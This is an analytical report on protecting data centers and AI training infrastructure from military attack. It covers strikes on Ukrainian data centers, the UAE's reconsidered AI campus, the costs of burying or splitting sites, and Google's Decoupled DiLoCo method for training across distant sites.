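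A surviving copy of the data also did little for people who needed the service that day. Cosmonova said after the first strike that distant copies had preserved all its clients' data, but two television channels suspended broadcasting and the public broadcaster's online video stopped, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. Public transport displays in some regions went dark because their software ran on servers in Kyiv, deputy minister Vitalii Balashov confirmed in RBC-Ukraine's *Чи можливий "блекаут" звʼязку?* (2026). He said companies that had already duplicated their systems came through the strikes much more easily.

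The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that Ukrainian authorities had found no sign of damage to the communications of the armed forces or any state body, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пошуки альтернативної "перемоги"* (2026). The 2022 migration was meant to achieve this, but the result is weak evidence that the foreign copies were the reason. Russia may not have hit the buildings that state systems used, and users complained about faults in Diia, the government's app.

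### A "digital fortress" in Kyiv

Nobody has reported underground server halls at any of the sites Russia hit. Cosmonova and Datagroup used office buildings, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The ballistic missile that destroyed Datagroup's center in October would have severely tested even a purpose-built facility.

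Parkovyi comes closest to being a hardened site. The sponsored article in Forbes Ukraine called it a "digital fortress", with 50 tonnes of diesel in storage and a staff rest area under several meters of concrete. It was the only commercial data center in Ukraine with a Tier III certificate, which means technicians can service any part of the power and cooling without shutting the servers down. Thirteen of its 17 machine rooms had shielding, but iSoft Ukraine, which sells space there, describes this as protection against electric and magnetic fields, not explosions.

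None of these measures saved the site. The first strike forced it to suspend work, and after the second, six days later, there was fire inside and outside the building. UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026) reports that the company had given up on restoring it by October 1. No staff were killed. The data survived because Parkovyi sold backup at sites in Poland, Lithuania and Germany and had deployed its clients' data at sites in the EU.

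Parkovyi is weak evidence about bunkers, because the concrete may have covered only the people. It does show that a data center certified for reliable power can still be vulnerable to a drone or missile. Hardening also has to meet a higher standard against an attacker who returns after six days than against a single hit.

The government decided on September 25 to strengthen data center protection, and it set aside 518.3 million hryvnias (roughly $12 million) to back up state systems. Balashov says the plan uses underground sites, sites abroad and the cloud, with up to three copies of digital services. Officials are not disclosing what each site will get because Kyiv is still under attack.

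### Laws that keep data at home

Many governments still have rules like the one Ukraine dropped. Data-localization laws require certain data, often personal or government records, to be stored inside the country. Governments want their own courts and police to have access to the data, but not foreign ones. Laws that require only one copy at home still let a company keep a backup abroad, but laws that forbid export keep every copy within reach of the same enemy.

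Russia has had to loosen its rules while under attack. Putin's November decree on reserve capacity also allowed temporary use of computing capacity abroad, with approval from the FSB, the security service. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev said he would still rather see data centers go underground than leave the country, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу* (2026). Russia is much larger than Ukraine, so it has more room for copies at home, although Ukrainian drones reached three Yandex sites in four days.

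Kenny Huang, who chairs the organization that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, argues in CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* (2026) that laws requiring data to stay in a country can force a provider to choose between losing the data and breaking the law to save it. He proposes an international protocol that would let encrypted data move temporarily to havens agreed in advance. No such protocol exists, but a government can get much of the benefit alone by changing its law before it needs to move data, as Ukraine did.

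For AI services, the obstacle is mostly the customers' data. A company may be free to keep its model weights in several countries, but if a hospital's records must legally stay in their home country, a surviving site abroad can't process them.

### A data center with the status of an embassy

Estonia keeps some of its state data at a center in Luxembourg under an arrangement called a data embassy, in which the host country gives the site protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Ukraine wants a data embassy too and has held talks with Luxembourg and other countries, according to UA.News' *Україна планує створити дата-центр за кордоном для захисту державних даних* (2026). It had not chosen a location because officials were still assessing the security of each offer.

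Diplomatic status would not extend Ukrainian law to the site, though it would add guarantees for the equipment and its communication lines. Ukraine would store only public and confidential data there, not secret information.

Balashov himself made the main objection to keeping data abroad when he said in 24 Канал's *Хмари під обстрілами* (2025) that simply moving into other countries' infrastructure, which the state does not fully control, was no solution. The host country supplies the electricity and the network, and its next government may be less friendly. A commercial provider can raise its prices, suspend an account or obey an order from its own government. A data embassy reduces the danger from the host country but not from the provider, unless the state also owns the machines.

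Ukraine aims to avoid relying entirely on any one host country or provider. Balashov wants to keep a copy of state data in Ukraine, rehearse procedures for restoring systems quickly, and use several cloud providers instead of one. Each of these measures costs money, and a copy in Kyiv could be destroyed. But the domestic copy would remain available during a dispute with the host country or provider, and the foreign copy would survive a missile strike on Kyiv. Ukraine is unlikely to face both at once.

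### What Ukraine did not have to move

Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that data, unlike data centers, can be moved fairly easily. Ukraine's migration succeeded because nearly everything of value was data or ordinary software, and Amazon already had plenty of servers elsewhere to run it on.

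Ukraine had very little AI hardware to lose. Ukrainian data centers contain some accelerators, according to the operating director of the cloud company Ucloud in KP.UA's *IT-директор Ucloud Сергій Колесниченко*, but there is no sign of a large cluster. CNews reports that Maksym Aheiev, who runs the cloud company De Novo, said in 2025 that he knew of no large new data centers built in Ukraine in recent years. He put Ukraine's whole market for rented cloud infrastructure and platforms at just over $157 million that year, less than half a percent of the estimated price of a one-gigawatt AI site.

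Parkovyi, which RTVI describes as reputedly Ukraine's largest data center, had room for 400 cabinets. At the usual 4 to 5 kilowatts each, they would draw at most 2 megawatts, enough to power seven to nine of NVIDIA's current racks. A cloud company can find that much spare capacity in Frankfurt or Warsaw within days. An AI developer that lost a gigawatt campus could not replace it with spare capacity elsewhere, even if it kept copies of its model weights abroad.

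## The United Arab Emirates' redesigned AI campus and the price of building underground

Ukraine could protect most of what it had by copying files, but the value of the AI campus the UAE is building will lie mainly in its chips, which can't be copied. All of the UAE is within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Since the strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026, Emirati officials have been reconsidering whether to put so much hardware in one place and whether to bury some of it.

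### From one campus to a network

In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) site in Abu Dhabi. At full size, it could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project.

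The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster with an announced price of $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco (Middle East AI News, *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*). Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that by December 2025 builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete for the first 200 megawatts, which they expected to finish in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thought December 2026 more likely. It estimates the cost at $7.6 billion for those 200 megawatts and $37.9 billion for the full gigawatt.

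In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that called Stargate UAE a potential target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran. On September 11, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the campus. The story, carried by The Straits Times, cited six unnamed sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives.

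| Change to the plan | What Reuters' sources said | How many said it |
|---|---|---|
| First phase continues, with some protection against air attack | Expected | Two |
| Sites across the country replace the single campus | Likely | Four |
| Drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Already part of the redesign | Three |
| Blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling | Likely | One |
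| Some buildings underground | Under consideration | Four |
| The most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains | Under consideration | Two |

None of these changes is official. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review" to meet security standards, but it neither confirmed nor denied a redesign. OpenAI said it was making good progress and did not mention the layout. The Emirati technology ministry did not respond. Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and timing.

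The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, made the change sound settled, although the article acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the plan. The headline also applied the split to the wrong part of the project. The $30 billion pays for the first phase, which Reuters' sources expected to stay where it is.

Construction has continued through the war. State-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers when the fighting was at its worst, according to the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). In late October, Zanon reported a new Iranian threat and noted that everything beyond the first phase was planned but not yet built. The UAE can therefore still change its plans for the other four gigawatts cheaply. On November 2, OpenAI, G42 and the state oil company ADNOC agreed to use OpenAI's models in oil production,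 according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The deal suggests that the partners remain committed to the country, though it does not show where the data centers will go.

Two giant Emirati projects, the AI campus and Dubai's new airport, may go partly underground, according to Warner (2026) in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

### What each kind of hardening protects against

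Most data centers have some physical protection against intruders and car bombs, such as blast-proof windows, reinforced doors, fences and vehicle barriers. Missile attacks had "not been the top priority", John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). Experts told Axios that American sites could also be vulnerable to physical strikes, and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace them in wartime (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

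Thick concrete stops fragments and weakens the blast from a nearby explosion. Whether it survives a direct hit depends on the size of the warhead. Russia's new guidelines call for server halls, cooling and power supplies that can withstand shockwaves and shrapnel, according to Cybernews' *Russia desperate to camouflage its data centers*. That standard covers near misses and falling debris, like the debris that hit Oracle's building in Dubai, but a building that meets it might not survive a direct hit.

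Burial puts soil or rock between an explosion and the machines, and it makes the halls harder to see from the air. The American company Survival Condo designs bunkers 200 feet deep with concrete walls nine feet thick, modeled on Cold War missile silos. But a direct missile hit would still damage them, according to Jonas Mureika, a physicist at Loyola Marymount University interviewed for *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025).

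Separate halls limit how much one explosion or fire can destroy, as the fire walls and stairwells between two of OVH's buildings did in Strasbourg. Concrete or buried data centers also benefit from separation, because a battery fire inside a bunker with a single large hall can destroy everything in it.

Protected cooling and power keep an undamaged hall working. A rack that gives off more than 200 kilowatts of heat has to shut down almost at once if its coolant stops flowing, so an intact hall can be useless until someone repairs the pumps.

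Owners can't bury everything. A gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat, which has to reach the air or a body of water at the surface. Electricity and data usually arrive over long lines, generators need air and fuel, and staff need a way in. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cybersecurity, said in November that protection has to cover the substations, cable routes and subsea links that a site depends on, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

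Small bunkers can partly avoid the problem by generating their own power. Survival Condo says its designs could run independently for years. Diesel could not do the same for a gigawatt site. The 50 tonnes that Parkovyi stored in Kyiv would power one for about a quarter of an hour.

An attack could therefore shut down a buried AI site but leave its chips unharmed, as Yandex says its supercomputers were. The owner would have to repair surface equipment, which is far quicker and cheaper than replacing the chips.

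### How underground data centers have fared

Companies have put data centers underground for decades, usually in spaces others had already dug. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes one in a wartime civil defense bunker about 100 feet below Stockholm and another in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania site rents out 330,000 square feet of data center space. The cloud company RuVDS uses a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow with sealed compartments behind heavy steel doors, according to ServerNews.

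These sites show that servers can run underground for years. Most have never been attacked, so Israel is a better test of whether such sites can survive an attack.

Oracle opened a data center about 50 meters below a Jerusalem technology park in 2021, at an estimated cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Oracle's Israel manager, Eran Feigenbaum, said the site could take a direct missile hit without customers noticing, according to Israel Hayom (2021). He was describing the design on opening day, before the wars that might have tested it.

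MedOne, Israel's largest data center operator, has more than 25,000 square meters of space in underground, fortified sites. All of them stayed fully operational during missile attacks on Israel, according to a promotional article in Data Center Post. In March 2026, with Israel again at war with Iran, the company argued in *Why Underground Data Centers Are Becoming Critical Infrastructure in Israel* (2026) that most data centers are built for efficiency and growth, and that war had exposed a gap in their physical resilience.

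MedOne sells underground space, and no independent account of its record in either war seems to exist. Even if the claim is right, continuous service during air raids shows only that the power, network and staff held up. It would show that the roof can stop a missile only if one had hit it. Many surface buildings in Israel also came through the wars undamaged because nothing struck them.

### What it costs to dig

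The most quoted price comes from Jones's 2026 article, in which Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, said that a new nuclear-hardened underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice the price of building above ground. He expected construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years for a surface site. Hall sells bunkers, so he has a reason to make them sound affordable. His price is also for protection against nuclear weapons, which costs more than protection against drones. When Jones interviewed him and other bunker builders in 2025, none could point to a completed project for a corporate client.

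Hall's comparison with surface buildings is consistent with recent prices. The average American data center cost $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, up from $534 a year earlier, according to construction data in Quartz (2026). Hall's $200 million example is less useful because it assumes a site the size of a Manhattan block. The data centers in Quartz's figures cost $597 million on average, which works out to about 620,000 square feet each. At Hall's price, building one of that size underground would cost more than $1.2 billion.

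The closest thing to an engineering estimate comes from Denis Patrikeev of iKS-Consulting, a Russian firm that advises on data centers. He estimated that an underground site costs 30 to 40 percent more than a surface site with the same capacity and reliability, according to ServerNews, and attributed the difference to excavation, waterproofing and ventilation. UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground* adds fire suppression and evacuation systems to the list.

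Both estimates are for buildings without chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes an American data center costs about $10 million per megawatt to construct, or $10 billion for a gigawatt. The table applies the two estimates to that figure and shows how likely the loss of the whole site would have to be, over its lifetime, for burial to pay for itself. The calculation assumes a $38 billion site, leaves out the cost of downtime, and treats a buried site as indestructible, which favors burial.

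| Estimate | Increase over a surface building | Extra cost per gigawatt | Chance of total loss at which burial breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| iKS-Consulting | 30–40% | $3–4 billion | 8–11% |
| Hall | About 100% | About $10 billion | 26% |

When the chips are worth three times as much as the building, even an expensive bunker adds only about a quarter to the total cost, whereas it would roughly double the cost of a warehouse. Burial therefore makes more sense for AI hardware than for most other property, provided the danger is serious and the bunker works.

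The time needed to build underground may matter more than the cost. Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years needed in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If underground sites take more than three years, the UAE would lose that advantage.

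Reusing an old mine or bunker is much cheaper and faster than building new above ground, according to TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers*. Hall's lowest quote supports this, at $45 million for an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot. But few old tunnels have room for a gigawatt of machines and their cooling equipment. The UAE is also mostly flat desert, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is.

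Nobody seems to expect burial on the scale of the Emirati campus. The Russian government now prefers underground sites for its most important data centers, and experts predict that Russia will build 5 to 10 such sites by 2031, each with 5 to 10 megawatts. Together they would provide at most 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of the planned Emirati total. Rostelecom, a Russian telecom company, is considering a plan that starts with copying data, then spreads services over distant locations, and uses buried sites only for the most serious threats. That order fits the relative costs. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones in 2025 that distributing data across facilities protects it well at "a fraction of the cost" of a bunker.

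### What it costs to split a campus

A network of smaller sites would keep one night of strikes from destroying all five gigawatts of capacity, but it would give up some of the savings that led the planners to choose a single campus. Zanon points out that every additional site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

Spare equipment is harder to share across several sites. Suppose a campus needs 40 large generators and keeps 4 spares. If its owner divides the load among 8 sites with 5 generators each, every site needs at least one spare, so the number of spares rises from 4 to at least 8. Splitting the campus also requires more staff, because each site needs several security posts and technicians on every shift. Keeping one security post open around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week.

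Communication between sites also takes longer. A signal in optical fiber needs about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometers, roughly a thousand times as long as it needs to cross 100 meters inside a building. The delay hardly matters for answering requests, but developers have to change the training method to train one model on accelerators at several sites.

These costs would buy the UAE dispersal but no redundancy. To keep all its services running after losing one of ten equal sites, the operator would have to leave a tenth of the 5 gigawatts idle. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE, that idle capacity would cost about $19 billion.

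The UAE is only about the size of Austria, so the sites would also face the same enemy, as Amazon's zones did. Spreading them out helps if that enemy has few weapons to spare, but it helps much less in a long war.

### Defending the sites from the air

Air defense could protect the cooling and power equipment that has to stay above ground. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes two ways to provide it. A government can station dedicated defenses around each data center cluster or rely on the national system that also covers cities and military bases. He expects national coverage could cost more because a whole country is harder to defend than a few sites.

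Soliman's comparison favors a single campus because one set of defenses can cover it. If the UAE divides the project among ten sites, it has to buy ten sets, leave some sites without one, or rely on the national system. Soliman recommends against concentrating gigawatts in one cluster, but following that advice would make his option of dedicated defenses more expensive. He also asks whether a 50-megawatt site deserves the same protection as a 5-gigawatt one. A government that splits its campus may decide that no single site is important enough to defend.

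Soliman reports that by May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones at targets in the region. Of these, 150 missiles and 253 drones reached the ground and did damage, so the defenses kept out about 93 percent of the missiles and 95 percent of the drones. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

That conclusion is too optimistic for any particular site. The drones that damaged Amazon's data centers were among the 5 percent that got through. If 20 drones flew at one site, each with an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. Defenses that stop most drones are thus a good match for a building that can survive one or two, but not for a surface building with thin walls, even if the defenses perform as well as they did in the spring.

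### Whether the Gulf is still a good place to build

Soliman argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's main attractions. Its governments can invest $30 billion to $50 billion in a gigawatt of computing and wait decades for a return. Energy is cheap, and the region is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Brookfield Asset Management has also confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar will go ahead.

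Location is the weakest of these attractions for AI. By Soliman's figures, a round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. But most AI services, other than voice assistants and others that respond in fragments, can tolerate the longer delay. Cheap energy is a stronger attraction, although Soliman concedes that Iranian attacks on power plants could undermine it.

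Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) gave another reason for calm in March. The research firm DC Byte counted only a handful of affected sites among the Gulf's 233 data centers and said customers had successfully rerouted their major workloads. That case weakened the next month, when Amazon's whole Bahrain region failed. A count of buildings is also a poor guide to the risk for a 5-gigawatt campus, which would hold more computing than most of the other sites combined.

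The case against building AI data centers in the Gulf rests mainly on cost. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* asks how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment in a region under missile and drone attack. Just Security describes a model that assumes the war delays construction by six months, raises the cost of everything except computing equipment by 10 percent, and adds a yearly war insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States.

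Insurance prices suggest that the model underestimates the cost of war risk in the Gulf. Ordinary commercial policies typically exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover, which many Gulf businesses had dropped before the war to save money. About a month into the fighting, that cover typically cost 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, up from well under 1 percent in peacetime, according to an S&P analyst in Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. If that is the price for a year, insuring a $38 billion site would cost $2.3 billion to $3 billion annually, compared with $190 million at the model's 0.5 percent.

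Neither price directly measures danger. Insurers add a margin, and they charge more when hundreds of customers apply within weeks, as happened that spring. The figure also covers real estate in general, including hotels and offices that Iran had no particular reason to attack. It may therefore overstate the risk to an average building but understate the risk to one Iran has publicly named.

The two insurance prices lead to opposite conclusions about building underground. If an underground site could be insured for almost nothing, the savings would recover iKS's $3 billion to $4 billion in less than two years at wartime prices, but would take 16 to 21 years at 0.5 percent a year. ServerNews puts the working life of an underground data center at about the same length, 15 to 20 years. An owner who expects peace soon therefore has little financial reason to build underground, and the prospect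 of a long war is a reason to build somewhere else.

On July 14, the US Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE, removing one of the main obstacles to filling the campus. Just Security warns that the new rule encourages companies to build critical infrastructure within easy range of drones and missiles.

G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor. If it can move its work there in an emergency, and keeps enough of those machines free, it already has some redundancy outside Iran's reach. Neither tunnels nor a wider network of Emirati sites would provide that.

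## Training one model across several sites

Splitting a campus, as the UAE is considering, protects a training run only if the run can continue at the remaining sites. The usual training method makes that hard, because every accelerator has to wait for all the others. In April 2026, Google published a method called Decoupled DiLoCo that lets distant groups of accelerators work on one model without waiting for each other.

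### Why one fault stops the whole run

In each step of ordinary training, the software divides a large batch of text among many groups of accelerators. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and uses its share of the text to calculate how each weight should change. The groups must then exchange these results, called gradients, average them, and make the same change to every copy before the next step can begin.

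If one chip fails, its group can't deliver a gradient and the other groups have to wait. Microsoft executive Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a single slow part also leaves all the other GPUs idle. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, says the ordinary method assumes fast connections in a known layout, identical accelerators, and hardware that "fails only occasionally and recoverably".

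The last assumption weakens as clusters grow. If each chip suffers one interruption a year, a cluster of 1,000 chips has one about every nine hours, and a cluster of 150,000 has one every three and a half minutes. Kannan Raj, an architect at Oracle, called this "the tyranny of large numbers", according to RCR Wireless' *Scale-up, scale-out, scale-across take centerstage at OFC* (2026). In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) allotted 30 minutes to starting a run and 60 to keeping it running.

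When a group of chips fails, engineers typically either restart the run from its last checkpoint or use elastic training, in which the software drops the faulty group, continues with fewer chips, and adds the group back after repair. Elastic training still pauses the whole cluster each time a group is dropped or added back.

### How often to save a checkpoint

The usual rule for spacing checkpoints dates from 1974, when Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, calculated the interval that wastes the least computer time:

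interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

Saving more often takes time away from training but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. A failure comes on average about halfway through the interval between saves, so the run repeats about half an interval of work. At Young's interval, the time spent saving equals the expected time spent repeating work.

Suppose saving takes 2 minutes and the cluster fails every 180 minutes on average. The rule gives a best interval of √(2 × 2 × 180) = √720, or about 27 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 7.5 percent of the time, for a total of 15 percent. Saving every 10 minutes would waste about 23 percent, and saving every hour about 20 percent. A cluster four times as large would fail every 45 minutes and waste about 30 percent even at its best interval of 13 minutes.

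For an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.7 hours for each job it was running, Young's rule gave a checkpoint interval of 21 minutes. Engineers still use the rule, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), but large systems now write most of the checkpoint in the background while training continues. Only the pause in training counts as save time, typically a matter of seconds. With a 5-second pause and a failure every 180 minutes, the best interval is about five and a half minutes and the waste falls to 3 percent.

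The rule assumes that the last checkpoint survives the failure, so a checkpoint must be stored elsewhere to survive a fire that destroys the building. A checkpoint is about three times the size of the model because it also holds running averages that the software uses to decide how far to move each weight. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, that is about 6 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit link can send in 80 minutes.

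An owner who saves a checkpoint every 27 minutes could therefore send every third one, and would lose at most about 2 hours and 40 minutes of training if the site were lost. A link ten times as fast could send every checkpoint.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

In the original version of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), groups of accelerators trained separately for many steps and combined their results only occasionally. That greatly reduced the traffic between them, but they still had to wait for each other to do so. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a version that removes this wait.

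The operator first divides the accelerators into groups called learners, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. Accelerators within a learner train in the ordinary way and wait for each other, but learners do not wait for one another.

After each of these local steps, the learner copies its weights to the memory of its host computers and continues training. A separate program, the synchronizer, collects one fragment of the model from that memory. In Google's experiments, a fragment was roughly a twenty-fourth of the weights, so the synchronizer covered the whole model every 24 steps. Sending a small piece at every step can be done over a much slower link than sending everything at once.

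The synchronizer holds a master copy of the model. To update a fragment, it needs updates from a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. It averages how far the learners have moved each weight, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text. Suppose a weight is 5.0 in the master copy and three equally fast learners have moved it to 5.1, 5.3 and 5.5. The average change is 0.3, so the master weight becomes 5.3. If the third learner is down, the average change is 0.2, the weight becomes 5.2, and training continues. The full calculation also carries over some momentum from earlier changes. The synchronizer then sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their versions with it.

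With a quorum of one, the synchronizer may move on before most learners have reported, so Google added a grace period of up to one step. Google tested this with eight learners on two kinds of chip running at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. A quorum of one raised that to 100 percent, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the score recovered to 37.0 and the chips stayed fully busy.

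A learner that misses a few steps resumes with slightly old weights, and the incoming fragments bring it up to date. A learner that has been away longer gets a copy of the weights and running averages from a healthy one. During the transfer, it stores new fragments from the synchronizer and applies them once the copy arrives. Google limits the process to 24 steps so that the returning learner is not too far out of date. For a model with a trillion weights and five-second steps, meeting that limit would take a link of about 400 gigabits per second.

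### What Google's simulations found

The team tested the method with chaos engineering, which means deliberately causing failures to see how well a system handles them. The team assumed one interruption per chip per year and chose the numbers of chips arbitrarily. The table shows the share of cluster time spent on useful work.

| How the cluster trains | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
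|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, stopping at every failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic learner | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the smaller groups. Sixteen learners in a cluster of 2.4 million chips have 150,000 chips each, and they reach 86 percent, close to the 88 percent of a single elastic learner of that size.

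*Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's own announcement (Douillard, 2026), compares 88 percent for the new method with 27 percent for conventional training that stops at every failure. The figure for elastic training, which Google had already described for its Gemini 2.5 models, is 58 percent.

The model also has to be as good as one trained the ordinary way. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training without failures gave average scores of 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests. Training with eight learners and the simulated failures of 1.2 million chips gave 69.8 and 58.6. Those gaps are smaller than the differences between some otherwise identical runs.

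The results differed more after post-training, the later stage that makes a model useful to people. The model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo under failures scored lower than the ordinary one on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) but higher on school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8). Using more learners may also reduce quality somewhat. In tests on a smaller model, with failures at the rate expected for 2.4 million chips, going from eight learners to sixteen lowered the text score from 54.6 to 53.4 and the image score from 37.3 to 34.3. The team expects larger models and more training data to reduce that loss.

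The team used around a thousand real chips and simulated the larger clusters, including the one with 2.4 million chips. They did this by reducing the amount of data in a step whenever a simulated chip failed. The quality comparisons covered models of up to 9 billion weights. The largest run trained a model with 12 billion, about an eightieth of the size of Kimi K2.5.

### What this shows about losing a whole site

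The simulated failures hit single chips at random, and the chips came back. Douillard reports that training also continued after the loss of entire learners, which are groups of chips, and that the learners rejoined when they were back online. A destroyed data center is out of service for a year or more, and all its learners are lost at once. All eight learners could be in the same building, so the method protects a run from a fire or missile only if the owner spreads them over several sites, preferably not all within reach of one enemy.

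The synchronizer must survive too. It runs on ordinary processors and uses far less hardware than a learner, so protecting it would be cheap. Google divides it into parts, one for each learner, and each part keeps running when its learner fails. If a part were housed at the same site as its learner, one strike could destroy both. The method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* still relies on checkpoints to recover from failures it cannot otherwise handle. Each surviving learner would have a nearly current copy of the weights, so an owner who lost the synchronizer would lose little of the model itself.

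If eight equal sites are training a model and one is destroyed, its capacity is lost, but the other seven continue at 87.5 percent of the original speed, so a run with 70 days left takes 80. That is much better than stopping until another large site is free. Dispersing a fixed stock of chips doesn't by itself reduce the share an attacker can expect to destroy, but training across sites makes the surviving chips more useful because a run can use them even if they are scattered.

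The table contains little about this advantage. Stopping for a few minutes after losing a building hardly matters, because such a loss may never happen during a run. Elastic training could also continue after the loss if the remaining sites had complete copies of the model. Google's method matters here mainly because it needs so little communication that the sites can be far apart without expensive links. The team calculated that, to keep their chips computing 95 percent of the time, eight data centers training a 5-billion-weight model at one step per second would need links of 198 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 0.84 gigabits per second with Decoupled DiLoCo.

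### How far apart sites train in practice

Google spread the 12-billion-weight run over four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that it ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have over the same links. The research team called the comparison somewhat contrived because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much faster links. If traffic grows in proportion to the model, a trillion weights would need roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second, which dedicated fiber can easily carry.

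Ordinary training also works over long distances if the links are fast enough. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center and then split between two about 1,000 kilometers apart. The split run reached more than 96 percent of the single-site speed. Google had divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings that were close together, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*.

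Microsoft's AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same training jobs over dedicated fiber. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft says the second site is so far away because no single place offered enough land and power. The company has not named a model trained across both sites.

Microsoft did not spread training across sites for survival, and it cut back on redundancy inside the Atlanta building. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), it chose a location with a reliable electricity grid and left out the generators, batteries and duplicate power feeds that normally protect computers. Microsoft says the site can reach 99.99 percent availability, or 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the usual cost of 99.9 percent, which allows almost nine hours. Leaving out the backup equipment saves money and construction time, but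 it makes the GPUs depend entirely on the grid.

Smaller companies have begun to link sites too. DriveNets (2026), which sells networking equipment, announced that it had joined two GPU data centers 52 miles apart into one cluster for the cloud company WhiteFiber, using a 111.2-terabit-per-second connection. Public researchers have linked sites much more loosely. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a model of 0.6 billion weights on LUMI in Finland, Frontier in Tennessee and Snellius in the Netherlands, three supercomputers with no shared network. Sites could join the run late or leave on a schedule, as they would have to if an operator lost a site and later replaced it.

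At the largest scale, most effort still goes into bigger sites and the connections near them. Meta credits its Muse models to the first phase of Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale cluster described in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google's new Virgo network links a whole campus into one system, and that delay and congestion still limit longer connections.

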